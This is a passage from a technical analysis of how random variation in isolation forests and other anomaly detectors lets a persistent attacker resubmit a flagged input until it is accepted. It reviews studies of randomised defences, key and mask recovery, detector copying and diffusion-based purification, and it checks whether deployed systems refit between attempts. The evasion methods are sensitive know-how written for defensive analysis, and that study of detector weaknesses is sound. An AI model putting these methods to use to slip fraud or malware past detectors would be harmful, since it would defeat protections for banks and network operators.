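Adding a fifth point, 3, to the earlier example gives the data 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. For the point at 10, the four gaps contribute 0.10, 0.11, 0.13 and 1, which add up to a mean path of 1.34. For the point at 1, they contribute 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.78, which add up to 3.28. Since $c(5)$ is 2.57, an infinite forest with a cut-off of 0.5 flags the point at 10 and accepts the point at 1.

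An infinite forest also flags the point at 0, with a score of 0.505, because its mean path of 2.53 is barely under the cut-off. The point is an ordinary member of the group from 0 to 3, but points at the edge of the data are easier to isolate than points in the middle.

To see how often a finite forest would get these labels "wrong", one needs $\sigma$ as well, and the reasoning behind the formula supplies it. A gap adds a split to the path of $x$ only if the first cut to land anywhere between $x$ and the far end of that gap lands in the gap itself. The chance of this is $r_g = w_g/D_g(x)$, the gap's width divided by the distance to its far end. The path length is therefore a count of independent yes-or-no events, one for each gap. Its mean is the sum of the chances, and its variance is

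$$\sigma^2 = \sum_{g=1}^{n-1} r_g\,(1-r_g).$$

For the point at 10, $\sigma$ is 0.55. Its margin of 1.23 splits is more than 22 times the standard deviation of a 100-tree average, so an attacker could resubmit it indefinitely without success. For the point at 0, $\sigma$ is 0.83 and the margin is 0.03 splits, so about a third of 100-tree forests accept it.

*AIDA* (Souto Arias, Oosterlee and Cirillo, 2022) gives the mean and this variance for a point at the end of a line. Its detector sorts all the other points by their distance from the one being tested, so the tested point is always at the end. The paper also proposes using the variance as an outlier score. A point deep in a cluster usually takes many splits to isolate but sometimes takes few, whereas a point that every tree isolates at the first split has zero variance. Blatant outliers are therefore safe from flipping for two reasons,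 because their scores are far from the threshold and vary little between runs.

With a realistic 256 points, evenly spaced, and no depth limit, the variance formula gives a $\sigma$ of 2.1 at either end of the line and 2.8 in the middle. The depth limit in ordinary forests should reduce these figures somewhat, so the value of 2 in the bank example is reasonable.

Theorem 3.5 of *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* (2025) gives the formula for a point anywhere on the line. Szalai and Horváth credit the formula to that paper and add a shorter proof. The 2025 paper presents the theorem as the first theoretical description of a forest's output, but *AIDA* had already given the same formula for a point at either end. For an interior point, the theorem adds together the sums for the two sides. Pelletier (2024), in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest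 anomaly detection method*, had also derived an analytical expression for the limit of infinitely many trees.

*A Mathematical Assessment of the Isolation Tree Method for Outliers Detection* (2020) uses the law of large numbers to prove that a forest approaches this limit. *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* also bounds the error. With $T$ trees grown on $n$ points, the chance that the average path is off by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $2\exp(-2\epsilon^2T/n^2)$. This bound is too loose for choosing the size of a forest, because it covers the case where path lengths vary as much as possible. With 256 points, guaranteeing an error below 0.3 splits in 95% of runs would take 1.3 million trees. Under the normal approximation with $\sigma = 2$, about 170 trees are enough.

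### Is one run enough?

In *An in-depth study and improvement of isolation forest* (2022), Chabchoub, Togbe and colleagues ran isolation forest ten times on one dataset and measured the standard deviation of its accuracy. They concluded that the noise was small enough for users to "rely on a single execution of Isolation Forest".

Azzari and Bicego (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of the Stability of Isolation Forest Results*, call that conclusion "rather superficial". They used the standard settings and 12 datasets, 11 of them in the same version as in the papers that introduced the isolation forest. On each dataset they fitted one forest, then 200 more, and compared the AUROC of each later forest with that of the first. They tested whether the two differed by more than chance would explain, at a 5% significance level corrected for multiple tests.

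On Mulcross, an artificial dataset, 197 of the 200 later forests differed significantly from the first, while none did on Breastw, a breast cancer dataset. The table covers these and six other datasets, with outlier counts calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Dataset | Points | Outliers (approx.) | Runs that differ from the first | Lowest and highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mulcross | 262,144 | 26,000 | 197 of 200 | 0.924–0.978 |
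| Shuttle | 49,097 | 3,400 | 180 of 200 | 0.995–0.999 |
| Cover | 286,048 | 2,600 | 176 of 200 | 0.796–0.949 |
| Http | 567,497 | 2,300 | 169 of 200 | 0.997–1.000 |
| Smtp | 95,156 | 30 | 12 of 200 | 0.892–0.925 |
| Ionosphere | 351 | 130 | 1 of 200 | 0.839–0.866 |
| Arrhythmia | 452 | 70 | 0 of 200 | 0.777–0.832 |
| Breastw | 683 | 240 | 0 of 200 | 0.982–0.990 |

A single run is unreliable on the Cover dataset, where two forests that differ only in their seed can have AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.80. A user would judge the method quite differently depending on which one they ran.

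The counts of significant differences are a limited guide to how much AUROC varies, because a significance test picks up smaller differences when it has more data. On Shuttle, AUROC never moved by more than 0.004, yet 180 runs count as different, while on Arrhythmia it moved by as much as 0.055 and no run does. Shuttle has about fifty times as many outliers as Arrhythmia. Azzari and Bicego explain the pattern by the overlap between subsamples. In a small dataset, trees that each draw 256 points draw mostly the same ones, so the forests come out alike. This effect is real, but it can't explain Smtp, which has 95,156 points and only 12 significant runs. Smtp has only about 30 outliers, too few for the test to detect much.

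The 200 comparisons on each dataset also all use the same first forest, so if that forest is unusual, nearly all the others will differ from it. This may have happened on Mulcross, where the first forest scored 0.947 and the rest averaged 0.956. The ranges of AUROC are better evidence than the counts. They indicate that ten repetitions on one dataset were too few to declare the isolation forest stable in general, although its overall performance varies little on most of these 12 datasets.

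Azzari and Bicego repeated the experiment with 200, 400 and 800 trees and found fewer significant differences in many cases, as the statistical account predicts, though problems could remain on difficult datasets with many outliers. Some of the improvement may be an artefact of how they built the forests. To save time in the first experiment, they grew 2,000 trees and drew each forest's 100 from that pool. If they drew the larger forests from the same pool, any two forests of 800 shared about 320 trees and so agreed more than independent forests would. *Isolation forests* (2021) reports that AUROC on many datasets also improves beyond the usual 100 trees, and recommends 200 as a safer number.

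Azzari and Bicego then looked for a cause in the way a forest combines its trees. Leaving out the constant $c(n)$, the score is a product with one factor for each tree:

$$2^{-\bar h(x)} = \prod_{k=1}^{T} 2^{-h_k(x)/T}.$$

Research on combining classifiers has found that products are fragile, since one very low factor can ruin the result, and that sums are more forgiving. They therefore tried several other rules on three datasets:

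| Rule for combining trees | Shuttle | Mammography | Pima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product (the standard score) | 180 | 75 | 20 |
| Sum | 150 | 50 | 0 |
| Sum without the most extreme 5% at each end | 150 | 48 | 4 |
| Median | 140 | 64 | 14 |
| Maximum | 158 | 34 | 0 |
| Minimum | 200 | 80 | 30 |

The entries are again the number of runs, out of 200, that differ significantly from the first. The sum, the trimmed sum and the median reduced the count without a significant loss of AUROC. The maximum also reduced it, but with a large loss of AUROC.

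The explanation is less convincing than the result. Because each path length is divided by $T$, a single tree has little effect on the score. In a forest of 100 trees, one path length that is ten splits too long raises the average by 0.1 and lowers a score of 0.500 to 0.497. Each factor in the product lies between about 0.9 and 1, and over that range adding the factors ranks the points almost exactly as multiplying them does. If the sum is more stable, there must be another reason, perhaps how the program scaled each tree's score or a less unusual first forest. A defender who wants fewer flips has better grounds for using more trees than for replacing the product with a sum.

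### Overall accuracy and one point's label

Chabchoub and colleagues measured accuracy, and Azzari and Bicego measured AUROC. Neither measure determines how often one malicious point gets through.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 payments, 20 of them fraudulent, and flags the 50 with the highest scores. AUROC compares every fraudulent payment with every legitimate one, which makes 19,600 pairs. If the fraudulent payment in 50th place swaps with the legitimate one in 51st, only one pair changes. AUROC falls by 0.00005, and the bank accepts the fraudulent payment. If a different fraudulent payment instead drops from 200th place to 600th, past 400 legitimate ones, AUROC falls by 0.02, but no label changes because the bank accepts the payment at either rank. Accuracy can also hide changed labels, since a newly missed fraud and a newly caught one cancel out.

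Ionosphere is among the most stable of the 12 datasets by AUROC, but the outliers a detector catches in it can change enough between runs to help an attacker. In Azzari and Bicego's experiment, only one of 200 forests had a significantly different AUROC. When Ahmed and Neamtiu restarted a detector on the same 351 radar readings, one restart let through 16 outliers that the previous run had caught.

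The same caution applies to averages over many datasets, such as those in the benchmark Szalai and Horváth used to test their own method, whose basic version uses no random numbers. In that benchmark, the isolation forest's AUROC varied by about 2% of its mean across ten seeds.

Large datasets are a further problem for the view that flips affect only a few borderline points. Semenikhin, Kornilov and colleagues (2024), in *Real-bogus scores for active anomaly detection*, searched about 67 million records of how objects in the sky change in brightness. They ran an isolation forest three times with different seeds and inspected the 100 most anomalous objects from each run by hand, looking for artefacts such as satellite tracks and camera faults. The three lists contained 11, 48 and 22 artefacts. The second list had 37 more artefacts than the first, so at least 37 of its 100 objects were missing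 from the first.

This variation is still sampling noise. A forest of 100 trees with 256 points each is built from at most 25,600 objects, less than 0.04% of the data, and among 67 million objects the 100th and 101st most anomalous are likely to have almost identical scores. But when a threshold flags a tiny fraction of an enormous dataset, the points close enough to it for noise to change the result can be a large share of those flagged, even though they are a negligible share of all points. An attacker would resubmit only the flagged points.

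### New data and stable mistakes

So far, only the random numbers have changed, while the data have stayed the same. A detector that refits on new records also varies because its data change, and adding trees does not reduce that variation.

*Are Outlier Detection Methods Resilient to Sampling?* (Berti-Equille, Loh and Thirumuruganathan, 2019) proposes a measure for a closely related problem. It calls a method resilient if the method flags the same points when it learns from a sample as when it learns from the whole dataset. One illustration takes a 10% sample of 1,500 points and applies two simple rules to each feature. Limits set at three standard deviations from the mean barely changed, but limits based on quartiles changed noticeably, because a sample gives a better estimate of the mean and variance than of the quartiles. Quantile thresholds may be unstable for the same reason, since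 they also have to be estimated from data.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, measured how far the score of a single input moves. They studied detectors that decide whether an image is unlike the reference images that the system has on file. For each query they resampled the reference set 200 times, drawing from it at random with replacement, and recorded the standard deviation of the score, which they call verdict instability. Writing it as $v(x)$, with $s(x)$ for the score and $t$ for the threshold, they estimate the chance that a verdict reverses as

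$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|s(x)-t|}{v(x)}\right).$$

This formula has the same form as the one for the forest, a margin divided by a standard deviation, with reference images in place of trees. The standard deviation also shrinks in the same way. Lee and Kang found that it is roughly the spread of the nearest class of images, measured in the direction of the query, divided by the square root of the number of reference images in that class. This approximation accounted for 82% to 97% of the variation in measured instability across four image collections. In a set of skin-lesion images, the classes ranged from 80 to 4,693 reference images, so for the same spread, a verdict based on the smallest class is nearly eight times as unstable as one based on the largest.

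They did not test isolation forests, but the two kinds of variation combine in a simple way. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of a point's long-run path length from one set of training records to another. The acceptance probability on a refit with new records and new random numbers is then approximately

$$p(x) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/T}}\right).$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.2 for the fraudulent payment with a margin of 0.3. The probability is then 14% with 100 trees and 8.5% with 500, and it never falls below 6.7%, however many trees the bank adds. When the data doesn't change, 500 trees bring it down to 0.04%. If the bank only added one day's records to a year's worth, $\tau$ would be much smaller, and consecutive refits would share most of their data, so the attacker's attempts would not be independent draws. Even so, removing the noise from the random numbers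 removes only part of the variation.

Lee and Kang point out that a reproducible verdict can still be wrong. A forest with infinitely many trees makes the same mistakes every time. Pelletier proved that, as the dataset grows, an isolation forest fails to detect anomalies that form a dense cluster, an effect known as masking. *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* finds that the method is less sensitive to anomalies in the middle of the data than a detector based on distances to nearest neighbours. Isolating an interior point takes at least one split on each side, so its path length is at least two, however empty its surroundings are. An attacker whose point is missed for either reason gets it accepted on the first attempt and does not need to retry.

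## The case that randomness protects a detector, and the reply

The noise in an isolation forest is a by-product of how the forest is trained. Some security researchers add randomness to detectors on purpose, to hinder attackers who work out what a detector accepts and shape an attack to fit. If the detector's rule changes from one input to the next, or depends on a secret, these attackers have less information about what it will accept.

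### A forest that changes with every email

Yang and Chen (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, use a spam filter made of a single decision tree to illustrate the problem. The tree checks for the word "remove" and the dollar sign, and a spammer can get an email through by using fewer dollar signs. If three different trees vote, the spammer has to change two features of the same email. If the filter picks two of the trees and accepts the email only when both clear it, the spammer may have to change three.

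Malware writers already probe detectors in this way. Yang and Chen cite a study that found many upload their programs to public scanning sites such as VirusTotal and keep modifying the programs until the scanners find nothing.

Yang and Chen's proposal starts from the random forest. Unlike an isolation forest, a random forest learns from labelled examples, and its trees vote on whether an input is malicious. Each tree trains on a random sample of the data and considers a random subset of features at each split, but the trees still tend to rely on the same features. Yang and Chen grew 100 trees on Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails described by 57 features, and 9 of the features appeared in at least 80 of the trees. A spammer who identifies those nine features can sway most of the votes.

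Yang and Chen change the forest in two places. During training, the program multiplies each feature's score as a candidate for a split by a weight

$$w = e^{-r\,d/c},$$

where $c$ is the attacker's cost of changing the feature, $d$ measures how easily a change could turn a malicious input into an accepted one, and $r$ sets the strength of the penalty. At a single split, $d$ is the difference between the shares of malicious examples on the two sides, multiplied by the share of all training examples that reach the split. If 1,100 of 2,000 emails reach a split that leaves 90% spam on one side and 10% on the other, $d$ is 0.8 × 0.55, or 0.44. The program takes the highest value in each tree and averages over the trees. With $r$ at 1.5 and a cost of 1, a feature with $d$ = 0.53 gets a weight of 0.45, while one with $d$ = 0.01 keeps almost its full weight. The trees therefore spread their splits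 over more features.

The other change comes when the filter is in use. The program sorts the trees into clusters that share few features, then draws a few trees at random from each cluster for every new email. For Spambase it draws 5 trees from each of 10 clusters, so 50 trees vote. Scoring is therefore random as well as fitting, and two copies of the same email can get different labels without any refit.

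To test the forest, Yang and Chen simulated an attacker who sees only whether the filter accepts an input. The attacker takes a flagged email, replaces one randomly chosen feature with its average value in legitimate email, and resubmits it, repeating this until the filter accepts the email. After 50 emails, the attacker ranks the features by how often changing them led to acceptance, and uses that order to modify new spam. Yang and Chen also ran the simulation on 45,390 network connections, about half of them attacks, recorded by decoy computers at Kyoto University.

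| Measure | Ordinary random forest | Randomised forest |
|---|---|---|
| Spam accepted after up to 4 changed features | 64% | 35% |
| Intrusions accepted after up to 3 changed features | 95% | 55% |
| Average changes needed, spam | 4.1 | 8.9 |
| Average changes needed, intrusions | 2.8 | 4.0 |

The randomised forest caught nearly as many unmodified attacks as the ordinary one, so the protection cost little.

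Unpredictability accounts for only part of the improvement. On the Kyoto data, evading the weighted forest without the random draw of trees took about as many changes as evading the full method. Spreading the decision over more features makes evasion harder even if the attacker knows which trees will vote. Yang and Chen prove a guarantee of this kind. If each feature appears in only one of the ten clusters, changing a feature can turn at most 5 of the 50 votes. An email with 35 votes for spam therefore stays flagged after any two changes, provided the same trees vote again.

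Yang and Chen also never test an attacker who resubmits the same email unchanged. Their simulated spammer changes the email before each resubmission, and the filter draws new trees each time. Some of the 35% may therefore have passed because of a lucky draw rather than the last change. The results don't show how many of the other 65% would get through if the spammer kept sending them unmodified.

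### Secret masks, secret keys and unreliable chips

Anagram, a detector for network traffic, uses one secret random choice. It records the short byte sequences in normal traffic and scores a packet by the share of its sequences that are new. An attacker can lower this share by padding a malicious packet with ordinary text, such as long web addresses from the target's own site. To counter this, each installation picks a random mask and uses it to split every packet into two parts. It scores the parts separately and keeps the higher score. The attacker doesn't know which bytes fall in which part, so the padding may end up in one and the malicious code in the other.

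Pastrana, Orfila and colleagues (2014), in *Randomized Anagram revisited*, showed that an attacker can recover the mask by sending the detector chosen inputs for a short period. They also reported that an attacker who knows the mask can evade Anagram more easily than if the detector had no mask.

KIDS, a network intrusion detector introduced in 2010, uses a key, an idea taken from cryptography. Both its model of normal traffic and its scores depend on the key, which should prevent an outsider from predicting them. In *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System*, Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues (2015) found that an attacker who gets feedback on test inputs can recover the key with only a small number of them.

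Resubmitting the same packet to either detector gains the attacker nothing, because the mask or key stays the same and so does the score. But every answer to a different packet reveals a little more about the mask or key. An obvious remedy is to keep changing the random choice, as some designs for hardware malware detectors do.

These detectors watch the low-level behaviour of a running program, such as how often it uses each type of instruction. In *Stochastic-HMDs*, Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh (2021) began by showing how easily an attacker can beat a detector whose output does not vary between runs. Their baseline, a small neural network, caught 92.6% of malware. The simulated attacker submitted programs, recorded the detector's labels and used them to train a copy, which disagreed with the original on less than 1% of test programs. The attacker then used the copy to choose instructions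 that would make malware look harmless, and inserted them in forms that did not change what the malware did, such as adding zero to a number. Inserting one instruction per block of code cut the detection rate from about 92% to about 24%.

To prevent copying, Islam and colleagues run the detector's circuits at a lower voltage without slowing the clock. Some calculations then fail to finish in time, which introduces random errors and shifts the boundary between malware and harmless programs from moment to moment. An attacker who tries to copy the detector gets inconsistent labels, and the original may still catch malware tuned to the copy. Islam and colleagues report that the method resists both copying and evasion, saves power and needs no retraining. An earlier design, RHMD, gets a similar effect by switching between several trained detectors, but it needs more hardware and power.

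### When a random choice is the best choice

Game theory gives a more general argument for changing the rule. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) survey such defences in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* and describe a 2014 result by Vorobeychik and Li about a defender with several classifiers. The defender's best strategy is to pick a classifier at random, with equal probabilities, for each input if the attacker is targeted, meaning that they want to get a particular malicious input accepted. It is better not to randomise if the attacker is indiscriminate and will settle for any input that gets through.

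Sethi and colleagues use a simple model of ten yes-or-no features to compare designs. A legitimate input has all ten set to "yes". One design picks five of the ten at random and accepts an input if all five are "yes". A random guess then passes one time in 32, compared with one in two if the detector checks a single feature and one in 1,024 if it checks all ten.

In the same model, randomising helps against a targeted attacker, who does more than guess. If the detector always checks the same five features, an attacker who discovers them can fake those five and ignore the rest. If it picks a new five each time, the attacker has to fake all ten features to be sure of passing.

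But suppose the attacker can fake only eight of the ten. The chance that a random set of five avoids the other two is 56 in 252, or 22%. If the detector picks a new set for every submission, an attacker who sends the same input ten times has a 92% chance of getting it accepted at least once. If the detector had picked one set and kept it, the chance would be 22% however often the attacker tried.

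### The Nag Factor

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, make this their main argument against randomised defences. They call the effect of repetition the "Nag Factor", a term from research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. Their attacker repeatedly sends the same input and sees only the label. Ahmed and Neamtiu studied the same attacker a year later in their restart attack. Lucas and colleagues expect such attacks where queries take few resources and carry little risk, and a single success is valuable.

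Their argument compares a random classifier with a fixed version of itself. Let $q(x) = 1 - p(x)$ be the chance that the random classifier labels the malicious point $x$ correctly on one attempt. If every attempt uses new, independent random numbers, the classifier labels $x$ correctly $N$ times in a row with probability $q(x)^N$.

The fixed version draws its random numbers once and uses them for every attempt. With probability $q(x)$ the draw is a good one for this point, and the classifier is right all $N$ times. Otherwise it is wrong all $N$ times. Its chance of withstanding $N$ attempts is therefore still $q(x)$. A number between 0 and 1 never grows when it is raised to a higher power, so averaging over all the points gives

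$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[q(x)^N\right] \le \mathbb{E}\!\left[q(x)\right].$$

The two sides are equal when $N$ is 1. With more attempts, the random version does worse unless each point is one it always gets right or always gets wrong.

A forest of 100 trees accepts the fraudulent payment with a margin of 0.3 splits in 6.7% of runs. If the bank refits the forest with new random numbers before each of 20 attempts, the chance that it refuses all 20 is 0.933²⁰, or 25%. If the bank instead chooses one seed at random and keeps both it and the data unchanged, the chance is 93.3%.

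The inequality holds on average over the possible draws. Lucas and colleagues state it for each point separately, which is too strong. In 6.7% of cases, the bank's seed produces a forest that accepts the payment every time, for as long as the bank keeps that seed. In those cases, the bank would do better to draw new numbers each time, since it would then refuse at least some of the attempts. A fixed draw protects most borderline points from repetition, but a few are accepted at the first attempt and at every later one.

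### Fresh noise and fixed noise

Lucas and colleagues tested the argument on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. One of the defences they used, randomised smoothing, makes several copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies the copies and takes a majority vote. The team classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and used the results to calculate how often a vote of any given size would be wrong. The fixed version of the defence adds the same noise patterns every time.

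The fixed version's accuracy stays level however often the attacker tries, because its answer never changes. The random version's accuracy falls with each attempt, and Lucas and colleagues found it less robust at every vote size they tried. Voting over more copies reduces the variation, but the random version still did worse with 100 copies, the number in the original design.

They then considered an attacker who does adapt. This attacker knows the whole model and uses projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's error. If randomness confuses such an attacker, the fixed versions should be easier to fool than the random ones. For randomised smoothing, the difference disappeared once about five copies voted. For another defence, which adds noise and then shifts the image towards one that is more probable under its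 model, the fixed and random versions performed almost identically.

DiffPure was the exception. It adds noise to an image, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a neural network that generates images by turning noise into a picture step by step. This is meant to remove the attacker's changes before the image reaches a classifier. The table gives DiffPure's robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still labeled correctly under attack.

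| Noise in DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| New for every image | 88% |
| Two patterns in alternation | 83% |
| One fixed pattern | 67% |

Fixing the noise reduced the protection by 21 percentage points, so randomness did hinder this attack. Lucas and colleagues emphasise that the fixed version kept about three-quarters of the protection, and that rotating three noise patterns worked as well as using fresh noise. They conclude that most of the protection comes from cleaning the image.

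Alternating between two patterns is predictable, and an attacker who knew about it could allow for both. It probably worked because the attack chose each change to suit one pattern, but the change was then tested against the other. If so, some of the 88% reflects a weakness in the attack rather than the strength of the defence.

Alternation also limits what an attacker can gain by resubmitting. With $k$ independent patterns in rotation, the attacker can collect only $k$ different answers, so the detector's chance of withstanding any number of attempts is $q(x)^k$. For a point that a single pattern labels correctly 93.3% of the time, this chance is 87% with two patterns and 81% with three. With fresh noise on every run, it falls towards zero as the number of attempts grows.

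Later work attributes much more of DiffPure's protection to randomness. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) gave the attacker the exact noise that the defence would use. Robust accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10, and from 63.7% to 29.5% in a similar test on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. By this measure, about two-thirds of the apparent protection on CIFAR-10 came from the attacker not knowing the noise. The difference from the earlier 67% may partly reflect how much of the noise each team fixed. Lucas and colleagues describe fixing the noise that DiffPure adds at the start, while Yuezhang and Wei also fixed the noise that it draws during the cleaning.

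They also investigated why the noise hinders an attacker. The best changes to an image under one draw of noise had an average correlation of just 0.08 with the best changes under another. Choosing changes that work well on average over many draws raised the correlation with the best attack to only 0.17, and the defence still had a robust accuracy of 59.3% on CIFAR-10.

Yuezhang and Wei count only the 23.7% as genuine robustness, because the rest could disappear if someone finds a better attack. The DiffBreak attack has since shown that this can happen. It alters broad, smooth patterns in the image rather than fine detail, and these patterns look natural and survive the cleaning. *TARO* (2026) reports that a version of DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 0.0% against it. The attack averaged over 20 draws of noise, so the attacker did not need to know which noise would come next. The test was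 small, with 64 images in each of three trials, but a score of zero leaves little doubt that this defence fails against the attack. *TARO* also proposes its own defence, which held up considerably better.

### Learning the rule and repeating the input

The two sides assume different attackers. Yang and Chen's attacker must learn which changes will get a malicious input accepted, and inconsistent answers make that harder. The attacker in the Nag Factor argument has nothing to learn and benefits from the inconsistency. How much each attacker gains or loses depends on how often the detector makes its random choice.

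| Timing of the random choice | Attacker who learns the rule | Attacker who resubmits |
|---|---|---|
| Once, then kept secret (Anagram, KIDS) | Hindered until queries reveal the secret | Gains nothing |
| For every input (the randomised spam forest, the low-voltage chip) | Hindered by inconsistent answers | Gets a new chance with every submission |
| At every refit (an ordinary isolation forest) | Can study one fit until the next | Gets a new chance with every refit |

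The protection also depends on the amount of noise. In the bank example, a criminal who knows how to adjust the payment can aim for 0.4 splits, or two standard deviations, beyond the threshold, and about 98% of forests will then accept it. This attacker needs only a small safety margin to overcome the randomness, while a criminal who can't adjust the payment at all gets a new chance at every refit. An ordinary isolation forest therefore gets little of the protection Yang and Chen wanted and remains open to retries.

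DiffPure is at the other extreme. Yuezhang and Wei estimate that its internal noise affects the cleaned image about 170 times as much as small changes to the input do. Noise on that scale can mislead an attacker who is trying to learn, but it can also change the label of an unmodified input. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports this effect in an attack on a diffusion defence, whose output varied so much that it sometimes misclassified images it had otherwise got right. The paper estimates worst-case accuracy at 14.1% after 100 steps of the attack.

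Repetition can also favour the defender. A hardware malware detector can stay on and check a running program many times, and the malware may have to pass every check. If the malware has an 80% chance of passing each check independently, its chance of passing ten in a row is 11%. The Nag Factor applies when one acceptance is enough, as with a payment that the bank can't recall.

An attacker who wants to learn about the detector can also average out the noise by repeating queries. About 100 submissions are enough to tell whether a detector accepts an input 40% or 50% of the time, because the observed rate then has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Randomness multiplies the number of queries the attacker needs, which is a real obstacle if queries are expensive or likely to raise an alarm. But an attacker who is submitting the malicious input itself can stop at the first acceptance,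 which takes 2.5 attempts on average at a 40% acceptance rate.

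## Does a retry meet a different detector?

A stored forest gives a flagged payment the same score every time, so a retry can succeed only if something on the defender's side changes between attempts. In the 2024 study, Ahmed and Neamtiu made such a change by refitting the detector before every attempt. Whether a working system refits before every attempt depends on how its operators set it up.

### Restarts and stored detectors

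The restart attack assumes that each new server process fits the detector again instead of loading a stored one. Ahmed and Neamtiu give no evidence for this assumption. The 2003 paper they cite on internet servers is about how servers handle threads.

The standard advice is to save a fitted model and load it later instead of retraining. scikit-learn's *Model persistence* explains how to do this and compares five methods. One of them, joblib, supports memory mapping, which lets many processes share a single copy of the model on disk. On the servers that Ahmed and Neamtiu describe, a thousand requests can then start a thousand processes that all score with the same trees. The UXL Foundation's *Model serialization (pickling)*, a guide to an add-on for scikit-learn, gives a typical arrangement in which the model is fitted on a large machine, saved to disk, and used to make predictions on smaller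 machines.

Refitting for each request would also be slow, because fitting a standard forest takes roughly 256 times as much work as scoring one payment. To score a payment, a program follows one point down each of 100 trees, whereas to fit the forest it sorts 256 points down each tree. It also needs access to the training data to refit.

Products that keep learning also have to survive restarts, so their makers store the model. Elastic, which makes the Elasticsearch search engine, sells anomaly detection for logs and other records. An older version of its documentation gives the default as one snapshot of each model every three to four hours. Elastic's *Reverting to a model snapshot* describes restoring such a snapshot after a system failure. OpenSearch, an open-source search engine that also offers anomaly detection, keeps active models in a cache and fetches any missing one from an index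 of saved checkpoints. Even if Chaos Monkey shut down such a server every hour, the attacker would not get a newly fitted detector.

Software upgrades are an exception. scikit-learn does not support loading a model saved by a different version, so an upgrade can force a refit. The guide recommends keeping the training data, the code, the version numbers and the model's cross-validation score, so the team can check that the new score is in the same range as the old one. That check would not catch individual labels that flip while the overall score stays the same. An unseeded detector therefore gives an attacker a new chance at each upgrade, but upgrades are rare and the attacker doesn't control them.

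### Functions that refit for every query

Some published code refits the detector every time it runs. Microsoft offers three such functions for Azure Data Explorer and Microsoft Fabric, its services for analysing large collections of records. Each function takes a set of time series, fits a scikit-learn detector to each series, and labels the points in that series. The functions save nothing, so the next query fits the detectors again.

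Only one of the three can give new labels to unchanged data:

- Microsoft's *series_mv_if_anomalies_fl()* fits an isolation forest of 100 trees, but the code sets the seed to 0. With the same data and software, every query builds the same forest.
- Microsoft's *series_mv_oc_anomalies_fl()* fits a one-class SVM, which uses no random numbers in scikit-learn.
- Microsoft's *series_mv_ee_anomalies_fl()* fits robust covariance and sets no seed, so each query starts its search from new random subsets.

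The last function meets the restart attack's condition, but its labels may still change very little. In the 2024 experiments, a restart of scikit-learn's robust covariance let through 2% of the outliers it had previously caught. Microsoft's example has only two features and about 340 readings per series, which probably makes it easy for every search to end at the same core.

An analyst runs these queries, not the attacker. If the analyst schedules a query covering the past two weeks to run every hour, the function evaluates the same record repeatedly while it stays in the window. A record that is missed at noon may be flagged at one o'clock. If any of those flags leads to an investigation, the variation works against the attacker, as it does for malware that has to pass repeated checks.

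### Scheduled refits

Many security products fit and score in separate steps and refit on a schedule. Splunk, whose software collects and searches machine logs, says its *fit* command builds a model and saves it as a file on disk, and its *apply* command runs that model on new data in later searches. For Enterprise Security, its product for security teams, Splunk gives the example of refitting daily, with each run replacing the previous model.

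On that timetable, an attacker faces a new model each morning, but no new random numbers go into building it. The product's default searches that use *fit* describe the data with a normal distribution, calculated from an average and a standard deviation, so yesterday's model and today's differ only because the records differ. An attacker may still succeed by chance when the average moves, but fixing a seed would make no difference.

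Splunk's wider toolkit also offers little scope for the restart attack. Splunk's *Algorithm support of key ML-SPL commands quick reference* lists four methods for anomaly detection, which do not include the isolation forest or robust covariance. The list does include the local outlier factor, which supports *fit* but not *apply*, so Splunk has to refit it for each search. Of these three detectors, it is the only one with no random step, so refitting it on the same data gives the same result.

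A more basic obstacle is that many of these systems never score a single request. One of Splunk's example searches counts the failed logins from each source in each hour and looks for unusual counts. If the average is 4 and the standard deviation is 3, the top 1% of the fitted distribution, which Splunk labels "extreme", starts just below 11. An attacker who fails twice in an hour raises the count from 1 to 2, and the eleventh failure makes the count an outlier. Each failed retry therefore changes the point being scored and brings it closer to the threshold. OpenSearch likewise combines the records from each interval before passing the result to its model, so resubmitting one record may not reproduce the same point.

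Random cut forests are closer to the isolation forests in the 2024 study. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers one in SageMaker, its machine learning service. According to AWS's *How RCF Works*, the program draws a random sample of the training data, divides it among the trees, and cuts each tree's share at random until every point is alone. Unlike an isolation forest, it is more likely to cut along features where the data are more spread out. A point's score reflects how much adding the point increases the complexity of the trees. The defaults are 100 trees and 256 points per tree, the same as for a standard isolation forest.

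SageMaker trains the forest once and then uses it to score new points. An attacker faces a new random sample and new cuts only when the customer retrains the forest. If the customer retrains every month, the attacker faces twelve new forests a year, regardless of how many thousands of attempts they make.

### When the attacker's own points enter the data

Some detectors learn from each record as it arrives. AWS's *Anomaly detection in Amazon OpenSearch Service* describes a random cut forest that models a running sketch of the incoming data and scores each point in near-real time. The detector changes between attempts even without a scheduled refit, partly because it learns from the attacker's own records.

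The four points used earlier, 0, 1, 2 and 10, show how this can happen. The attacker's point is the 10, and an isolation forest refits on all the data after each submission. The forest has infinitely many trees and no depth limit, which removes chance from the example. No split can separate identical points, so the program leaves the copies together and adds $c(k)$, the typical path length for a group of $k$ points.

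| Copies of the point at 10 | Mean path length | Typical path length, $c(n)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 2.17 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 2.21 | 2.57 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 2.88 | 2.90 | 0.503 |
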